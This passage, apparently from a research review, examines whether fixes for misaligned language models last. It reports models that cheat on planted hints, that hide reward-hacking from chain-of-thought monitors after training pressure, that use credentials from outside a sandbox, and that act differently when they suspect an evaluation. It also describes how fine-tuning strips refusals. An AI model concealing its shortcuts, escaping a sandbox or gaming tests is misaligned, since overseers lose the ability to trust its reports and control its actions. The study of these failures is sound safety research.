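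Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. The directions they shared also lay mostly outside those Nadaf found by varying style or topic, so they did not just reflect tone.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream, the same operation researchers had used on the refusal direction. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Unlike the feature penalty, the projection still worked after a second pass through the data. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

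The projection also eliminated the behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, as the model's score for giving bad advice in the trained subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This makes the 0.0% much harder to interpret, because a model that never learned to give bad advice has nothing to spread to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the capacity to represent any bad character. Both scores also come from the same rating of how well aligned the answers are, so anything that improved all the answers would have lowered both.

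Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf applied the projection only while an already misaligned model was generating text, it removed about 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions during fine-tuning, without altering the model's activations, had almost no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

Related interventions can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering.

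### A dose test for hidden behavior

Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none of them removed the misaligned disposition. One edit subtracted the persona component from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, but this component was only 0.3% of the total change. Another was meant to separate a standing tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad character on request, but it damaged that ability at least as much as the tendency.

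The remaining edit changed the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write along the persona directions. To find out whether this had removed the disposition or hidden it, Nadaf injected the persona signal at increasing strengths, or doses, and measured

margin = average log *P*(misaligned answer) − average log *P*(aligned answer)

on a fixed set of prepared answers. The idea is that a model that has lost the relevant machinery should need a larger dose before the margin starts to rise, and should respond less to each further increase. If the unedited model starts to respond at 0.15, for example, an edited model that responds only at 0.4 has probably lost something.

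The edited model started to respond at 0.15, the same value as the unedited model, and its response was about 21% steeper. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf says the subspace re-formed, but mentions no further training between the edit and the second extraction, so other parts of the network may have kept producing the signal.

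The dose test is hard to pass because the original model also responds to the injected signal, so even an edit that perfectly reversed the bad fine-tuning would fail. The test therefore shows whether a model can still act on a malicious persona, which is appropriate if the goal is to delete the persona. It cannot show whether traces of one particular bad dataset remain. Because the test supplies the signal from outside, it also measures the parts of the model that respond to the signal more than the parts that produce it.

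All three edits used closely related directions in the weights, and Nadaf found that these barely overlapped with the directions that fine-tuning had mainly changed. Editing the directions changed by fine-tuning might work better, but Nadaf did not try this after training. The results come from one author and one model, and the weight edits were tested only by measuring the probabilities the model assigned to prepared answers, not by having it write its own. The results are reasonable evidence that these edits fail, but not that all edits would.

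### Relearning after unlearning

Relearning tests that Deeb and Roger ran in 2024 showed that the unlearning methods of the time had mostly hidden knowledge instead of removing it, even though knowledge should be easier to delete than a persona because a researcher can write down what the model is supposed to forget. Facts from pretraining also seemed harder to remove than facts learned in later fine-tuning. Many unlearning benchmarks may therefore make a method look better than it is, because they test whether a model can forget invented facts that it was fine-tuned on.

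Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines forgetting with usefulness, in a benchmark about fictional authors. The best of seven other methods scored 0.83. But the new method also did worse after researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material, though the retraining may have taught some of that material from scratch.

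*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about biology and cybersecurity, a modest amount of retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU, the method that scrambles activity on harmful topics, and by 30 points after a variant of it. Some other versions seemed to resist retraining only because unlearning had damaged the whole model. A model that can barely learn or answer anything will pass a relearning test, so researchers also need to check its general abilities.

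Editing out a single memorized string is no easier. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* tested edits to several parts of a network, and none delayed the string's return beyond three training steps. A probe could still read the string perfectly from the edited model's activity.

### Training a fresh network on the old one's outputs

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) counts knowledge as truly forgotten when a model behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and calls achieving this an open challenge. Lee and colleagues showed that this standard is too weak if it covers only outputs. They trained a bilingual English-Korean model to match an English-only model's outputs almost exactly, but it relearned Korean quickly.

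A second student in the same experiment started from random weights, copied the same English-only teacher, and later learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. Both students had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what was already in their weights. The bilingual student began with a working knowledge of Korean, which the random student lacked. Copying the teacher's outputs, even on Korean text, hid that knowledge without destroying it.

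*Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues used it to make unlearning last. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a network with random weights. They tried this on Korean, and on multiplication and division in a model that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction. The new networks relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained without the unwanted data, as would be expected if the ability had been removed.

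The results depended on the method used to produce the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. A method that made the model maximally uncertain produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partly and then repairing it by distillation. They replaced each weight *θ* with

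*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size and *α* sets how much of the old network to overwrite. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26. Larger values of *α* made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

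These clear results come from models with about 100 million weights. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining did.

They also did not test distillation on a disposition. A student learns whatever appears in its teacher's outputs, and Askin and colleagues found that misaligned teachers passed on part of their misalignment. Distillation might not pass on a behavior that appears only after a rare cue, if nothing in the distillation text triggers it. That would make distillation a promising treatment for conditional misalignment, but someone would have to test it.

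### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, so that it doesn't have to be removed later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. In one version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another, they used a trained classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

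The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could answer without reading them. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

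They then trained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training (about 300 million tokens), more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defense that scrambles a model's activity on harmful subjects.

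This measures almost directly how much training a model needs when it has never learned something. By that standard, unlearning methods that fail within a few hundred steps have removed very little. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. Building the benchmark and its document collection cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

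The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well on questions that came with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defenses complement each other, but no combination withstood further training together with supplied text. The ability to use supplied text could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private, because the company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and keep it from everyone else.

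All these models were small by commercial standards and had no chat training. The tests measured factual recall rather than the ability to carry out a project. The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

*DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made it substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did. The models had up to 1 billion weights, and medicine stood in for a dangerous subject, with biology as the related subject to keep. One possible reason for the difference is that filters miss some text that teaches the subject. Another is that suppression makes the subject harder to learn. That would go beyond removal, since a model that simply lacked the knowledge should learn it at the normal speed.

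Some developers already filter their data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from a new model's pretraining text, and says future filters will screen for individual harms. The developers still gave the model safety training afterward.

### Shaping dispositions through pretraining text

Filtering works much less well for dispositions. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for safety. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and fine-tuned them on grade-school math. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterward.

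| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons about why things are harmful | 20.0% |

The full method also marks unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining and can steer the model away from text likely to need the tag. It lowered the rate to 8.4%.

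Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained on only the safest text did worst because it had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. This is plausible, but strict filtering also removes much ordinary knowledge, and a less capable model might be worse at refusing. The improvements in the later rows are larger and came from adding text. They show that pretraining can make refusals last longer, but they don't show that it removed the ability to comply.

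O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from this project. The filtered models were not consistently harder to make harmful through fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and a series of examples in the prompt could also produce harmful answers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied only what models read about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-weight models and tested them on two-choice scenarios, such as whether an AI should build a successor that serves its developers or one that secretly serves the AI's own goals. For 2,671 scenarios, they had language models write thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, including news articles, lectures and science fiction. They had none written for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any chat or safety training.

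| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 9% is striking because the added stories made up only about 1% of the text. The drop to 6% shows that the model had not just memorized the right choices. Part of the difference remained after chat and safety training. When the system prompt included a request for good behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

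This looks more like teaching a good disposition than deleting a bad one. Adding the stories only in roughly the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% versus 13.2% after later training). If the benefit came from never forming a bad disposition, starting so late should have helped much less. Many of the stories also described an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it, so the model had plenty of chances to learn about both options.

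Stories of well-behaved AI did not protect the models from emergent misalignment either. This is unsurprising if the malicious persona comes from reading about villains in general, because the pretraining text still contained all the human villains. The experiment also had the models choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task. Pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat their runs and see how much the results varied by chance.

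### Why a disposition is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of the training data. A laboratory technique, for example, has its own vocabulary and appears mainly in technical papers, so a filter can find most of the text a model might learn it from. Researchers can also check whether the model has learned the technique by asking it questions that have right and wrong answers.

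Deceit has no such vocabulary and isn't confined to one subject. A model can learn how people lie from *Othello*, a fraud trial, a warning about phone scams or a child's excuse about homework. Tice and colleagues' filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text just to exclude most discussion of AI and of sinister nonhuman characters. A filter for all human dishonesty would have to remove far more, and much of the lost text would have taught the model why dishonesty is wrong or how to spot it.

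It is also unclear what a successful filter would produce. O'Brien and colleagues showed that it is possible to build a model that lacks a specific piece of biology knowledge. But a model that understands *Othello* and has no capacity for deceit is hard even to describe, because following Iago's plan means working out what a deceiver would say next. A model that can follow the plan could refuse to deceive anyone in practice, but it would still have most of what it needs to do so.

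## How easily later training undoes a fix

Dispositions such as dishonesty are hard to keep out of a model, so developers mostly correct them after they appear. The correction then has to survive any later training. He et al. tested whether it does by planting a fault in a model, suppressing it in several ways and training the model further.

### Two planted faults

The main experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and two model organisms. One was the model that cheats on multiple-choice questions. Its training set had 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a piece of grading code. In the example answers, the hint comes up partway through the reasoning, which continues as if solving the problem and then ends with the hinted option.

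The other organism learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and became broadly misaligned. On eight open-ended questions, each asked 100 times, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

The cheating has a known trigger, so the researchers could write examples of the right behavior in that situation. They used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. The broad misalignment has no such trigger, so they used 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

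The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on these answers with three other methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the bad examples less likely. It worked poorly, leaving GPT-OSS-20B cheating 44.7% of the time. The third method, PEARL, is the researchers' own variant of GRPO.

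Researchers then trained the corrected models either on the bad data again or on 6,000 worked reasoning problems unrelated to the fault.

### When the new data is unrelated

The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B cheated. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the last two columns show separate continuations of the same corrected models.

| Correction | After correction | After unrelated reasoning problems | After 2,000 cheating examples |
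|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

After supervised correction, further training on reasoning problems with no hints in them nearly doubled the cheating rate. Training on the same problems did not revive emergent misalignment, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 3.62% after supervised correction to 0.88% after the further training.

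One possible explanation is that unrelated training pulls a model partway back toward its original behavior. Before anyone planted a fault, GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time but rarely gave misaligned answers. A partial return would therefore raise cheating and lower misalignment, which is what happened. This explanation would also fit the theory that models are elastic.

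A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, however, cheated less after training on the reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning had failed on it, leaving a cheating rate of 74.8%, which then fell to 5.2%, well below the original model's 19.8%. The reasoning data seems to discourage cheating by itself, at least in that model. He and colleagues do not report training the original models on the same problems, which would show how much of each change came from the data and how much from the correction wearing off.

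The misalignment result also comes from plain questions, which can miss conditional misalignment.

### When the bad data comes back

Training the models on insecure code again revealed much clearer differences between the corrections. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The dataset has only 6,000 examples, so the training in the last column must have repeated some of them.

| Model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
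|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Corrected with secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| Corrected with supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Corrected with reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Corrected with PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

He et al. call supervised correction fragile, and it is fragile compared with PEARL. But the first row of the table shows a model that had never been misaligned, so the comparison is also a kind of relearning test. All four corrected models became misaligned more slowly than that model. If a correction had simply removed the fault, the corrected model should have relearned it at about the same speed as the model that never had it.

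The corrected models were probably more resistant because, unlike the original model, they had just trained on good answers. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same corrective training before exposing it to insecure code. If it then resisted misalignment longer than the once-misaligned models, those models must have kept some trace of the fault. Without that comparison, the experiment measures how long a correction lasts but doesn't show whether the correction removed the fault or only suppressed it.

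### Practicing recovery from a bad answer

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) builds on Qi, Panda and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that has started badly tends to continue badly. PEARL deliberately starts the model's answers badly and rewards it for recovering.

First, the researchers have the misaligned model answer each training question many times and keep the answers that show the fault. During training, the corrected model sometimes answers a question from the beginning and sometimes continues one of the saved bad answers, cut off at a random point up to 256 tokens in. It writes several continuations from each starting point, and each gets a reward *r*. For cheating, the reward is +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. For broad misalignment, another model rates how well aligned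 the continuation is.

Training then compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. A positive *A* makes the continuation more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model continues a half-finished cheating answer four times and recovers once, for rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the recovery gets an *A* of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The weights change only in response to the words the model wrote itself, so the model never learns to produce the bad opening.

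If all four answers a model writes from scratch are good, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens most of the time once a correction has mostly worked, so the model learns little more from ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it still couldn't recover from a bad beginning to an answer.

The ability to recover from a bad opening should help when later training brings back the bad data. If that training makes half of the model's answers start badly, but the model continues only 2% of those openings, 1% of all its answers will be harmful.

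The model's own practice seems to matter, because a supervised version of PEARL did much worse. In that version, the researchers cut off the saved bad answers in the same way, added a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer, and trained the model to copy the added text. After later training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, 12.54% of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.67% for PEARL.

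Some of PEARL's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from extra computation, since it can sample three times as many answers per question. When both methods sampled 24 answers per question and skipped the short supervised stage that had come first, PEARL still did better, but by much less than in the main comparison. After 18,000 bad examples, 1.50% of the 800 test answers were misaligned with ordinary reinforcement learning (about 12 answers), compared with 0.12% with PEARL (about one).

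Another worry is that PEARL might have learned to score well with one judge, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards for broad misalignment and graded the final test. This is an unlikely explanation for the result, since three other judges found misalignment rates of 0.5% or less for PEARL after training on all the insecure code, compared with 13% to 17% for supervised correction.

PEARL still suppresses bad answers. It teaches the model to abandon them but does not try to remove whatever produces them. Training on enough cheating examples brought cheating back to 21.8%, and retraining at five times the usual learning rate brought it back strongly under every method.

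Plain supervised correction lasted longer than PEARL in one setting. When He et al. retrained Qwen3-4B on 500 cheating examples, the supervised and PEARL versions both cheated about 7.5% of the time. After 2,000 examples, the supervised version cheated much less than the PEARL version. He et al. attribute this to the supervised data, which showed the right response to the hints that trigger cheating. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of data gave no such advantage in GPT-OSS-20B. Still, a simple correction may work as well as an elaborate one when the fault has a known trigger.

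### Why stock refusals fade

How long a correction lasts also depends on what the desired answers look like. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that later training easily undoes refusals because models learn them as a fixed phrase with little connection to the request. When given 1,000 harmful instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its answers with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers.

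To see how a model learns a refusal phrase, researchers trained copies of Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe answer written for that request. The models learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, within about 100 steps, and then used them on harmful requests they had never seen. So a model can score well on refusal after learning little more than when to produce a particular sentence.

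The gradients, which are larger when the model has to change more to produce a text, showed a similar pattern. On a matched batch of four harmful requests, the gradient size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for answers written for each request. The measurement covers only the matrix that turns the model's final activity into word scores, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate the effects of wording and length.

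They propose training on more varied answers, which they call Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST). They generated these answers by prompting a chat model to analyze why each request was harmful and then respond appropriately. For two of the three models, they first had to weaken the chat model's tendency to refuse in stock phrases. With Llama, this lengthened the average answer from 36 words to 117.

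They then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, and then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions.

| Model | Safe answers in training | After safety training | After 10,000 ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
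| Qwen2.5-7B | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models trained on varied answers were safer at both stages, but most of their final answers were still harmful. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 with fixed refusals, so NEST ended with a lower rate only because it started with one. The Llama results are better evidence that training on varied answers has a longer-lasting effect, since the rate rose by 26 points with NEST and by 38 with fixed refusals. When the researchers continued training on 7,473 grade-school math problems instead, Llama's refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

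Part of NEST's advantage could also come from its longer answers, as with the misleadingly durable correction that Rao and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues checked that their judge did not simply score long refusals higher, but that does not rule out an effect of length on durability. Testing NEST with varied answers as short as the stock refusals would show whether the variety itself helps.

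Varied answers can also reveal more to a would-be attacker. By a strict standard, 5.2% of the NEST model's answers gave specific, usable details, compared with 4.0% for the model trained on fixed refusals. By a looser standard, the NEST model had the lower rate, at 20.8% compared with 23.5%.

Preference training gives the clearest evidence that a strong result at release does not predict a lasting one. After DPO on standard safety data, a Mistral chat model gave harmful answers only 0.06% of the time. After further training on the ordinary instructions, the rate was 75.4%. Building the preference pairs from more natural and helpful answers lowered this only to 71.3%.

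### Low rates in frontier models

Developers of the most capable models mostly publish how often a model misbehaves in tests, and it is easy to mistake a low rate for evidence that the behavior has been removed. An accidental experiment at Google shows one way these figures can mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the safety work behind one of Google's leading models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

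In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Terms related to hacking the task became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

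If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start of training, it took 126 by the end. It mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The number it mentioned fell by only a tenth, while the telltale vocabulary fell by more than half. Training had mainly suppressed the evidence, but anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that training had largely fixed the problem.

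Anthropic's figures are more informative because they measure actions. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report of a similar trend, in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

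A drop from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement under those conditions, but Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

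A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, the measured rate of misbehavior is

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

where *a* is its rate when suspicious and *b* is its rate when not. With *s* = 0.96 and *a* = 0, a measured rate of 3.1% would be compatible with *b* = 77.5%. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and nothing suggests that the true value of *b* is anywhere near that high. The point is that when a model is nearly always suspicious, the average says very little about how it acts when it is not.

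Some evidence suggests that suspicion does not explain the whole improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the same sandbox test, almost the same as Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5.5 is among the recent models that voiced suspicion less often, it reached a similar rate with less help from test awareness. Researchers could check this more directly by comparing the scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 mentioned a test with those in which it did not, or by making the scenarios realistic enough that it rarely suspects a test.

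Even if the low rate holds in real use, the model may still have the ability or inclination to break out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 are different releases, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of one correction. To test whether the behavior was removed, Anthropic would have to run a relearning test with examples of sandbox-breaking.

### The case for repairing as you go

A developer that runs a model on its own servers may not need to remove an unwanted behavior, because it controls every change to the model. It can repeat its safety tests after each update and retrain or hold back the new version if it does worse than the previous one. A fix then only has to last until the next test. It doesn't much matter to users whether the weights still encode the ability to produce insults, as long as the model doesn't insult them.

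Repair also often takes little training. As few as 10 examples restored lost refusals in Guo and colleagues' models, and a few hundred were enough to correct broad misalignment in other models. Training a frontier model takes far more, so a company could feasibly add a safety stage after every other kind of training.

Some fixes last, too, such as PEARL's correction of broad misalignment and the filtering of dangerous biology out of pretraining data. Google's interpretability researchers also report, in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning account for most of the safety-relevant properties they measured in Gemini. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to contribute little. If this is true of other models, much of what a developer adds after the supervised stage may leave earlier fixes alone. (It may leave earlier faults alone as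 well, since the properties they measured include cheating.)

Developers may also learn to predict when later training will undo a fix. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A company that knew a planned training run would reward cheating could change the run instead of repairing the model afterward.

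This situation suits companies that run their own models, and it explains why suppression has been useful in practice even though many experiments can reverse it. It also doesn't require anyone to work out how to delete the behavior.

### Faults that nobody finds

Developers can only repair faults they have noticed. He et al. assume that someone has already identified the bad behavior. PEARL also needs samples of the behavior to train on and a judge that can recognize it. Conditional misalignment is especially easy to miss, because the model can pass all the usual tests.

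Faults may be getting harder to find. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. One way to catch a model is to read its written reasoning, but Google's accidental penalty shows that training can make this reasoning unreliable. Anthropic has made the same mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that such mistakes make a company's safety assessments less trustworthy, although it credits Anthropic for reporting them.

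An unwanted behavior could also return after each repair. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities. One view in the discussion of this work is that safety training may undo or merely mask such a drive, and that more reinforcement learning would then bring it back. This is a conjecture, but a company could realistically alternate between the two kinds of training. If each round of safety training only masks the drive, the company depends on its tests to catch every return.

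The case that safety training repairs a model is weakest for open-weight models, because the original developer loses control of them on release. Suppose a small company builds a math tutor by training a downloaded model on several thousand grade-school problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training like this eliminated most of one model's refusals. The company would probably check the tutor's math, but it might never ask the tutor how to hurt someone, and so would not find out that most of the refusals were gone.

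If developers published their safety tests and a small corrective dataset along with the weights, a careful company could retest its tutoring model more easily and repair it in an afternoon. People who want the old behavior back would ignore both. The only obstacle for them is the data, skill and computing power needed to restore it, which low rates of the behavior at release do not measure.
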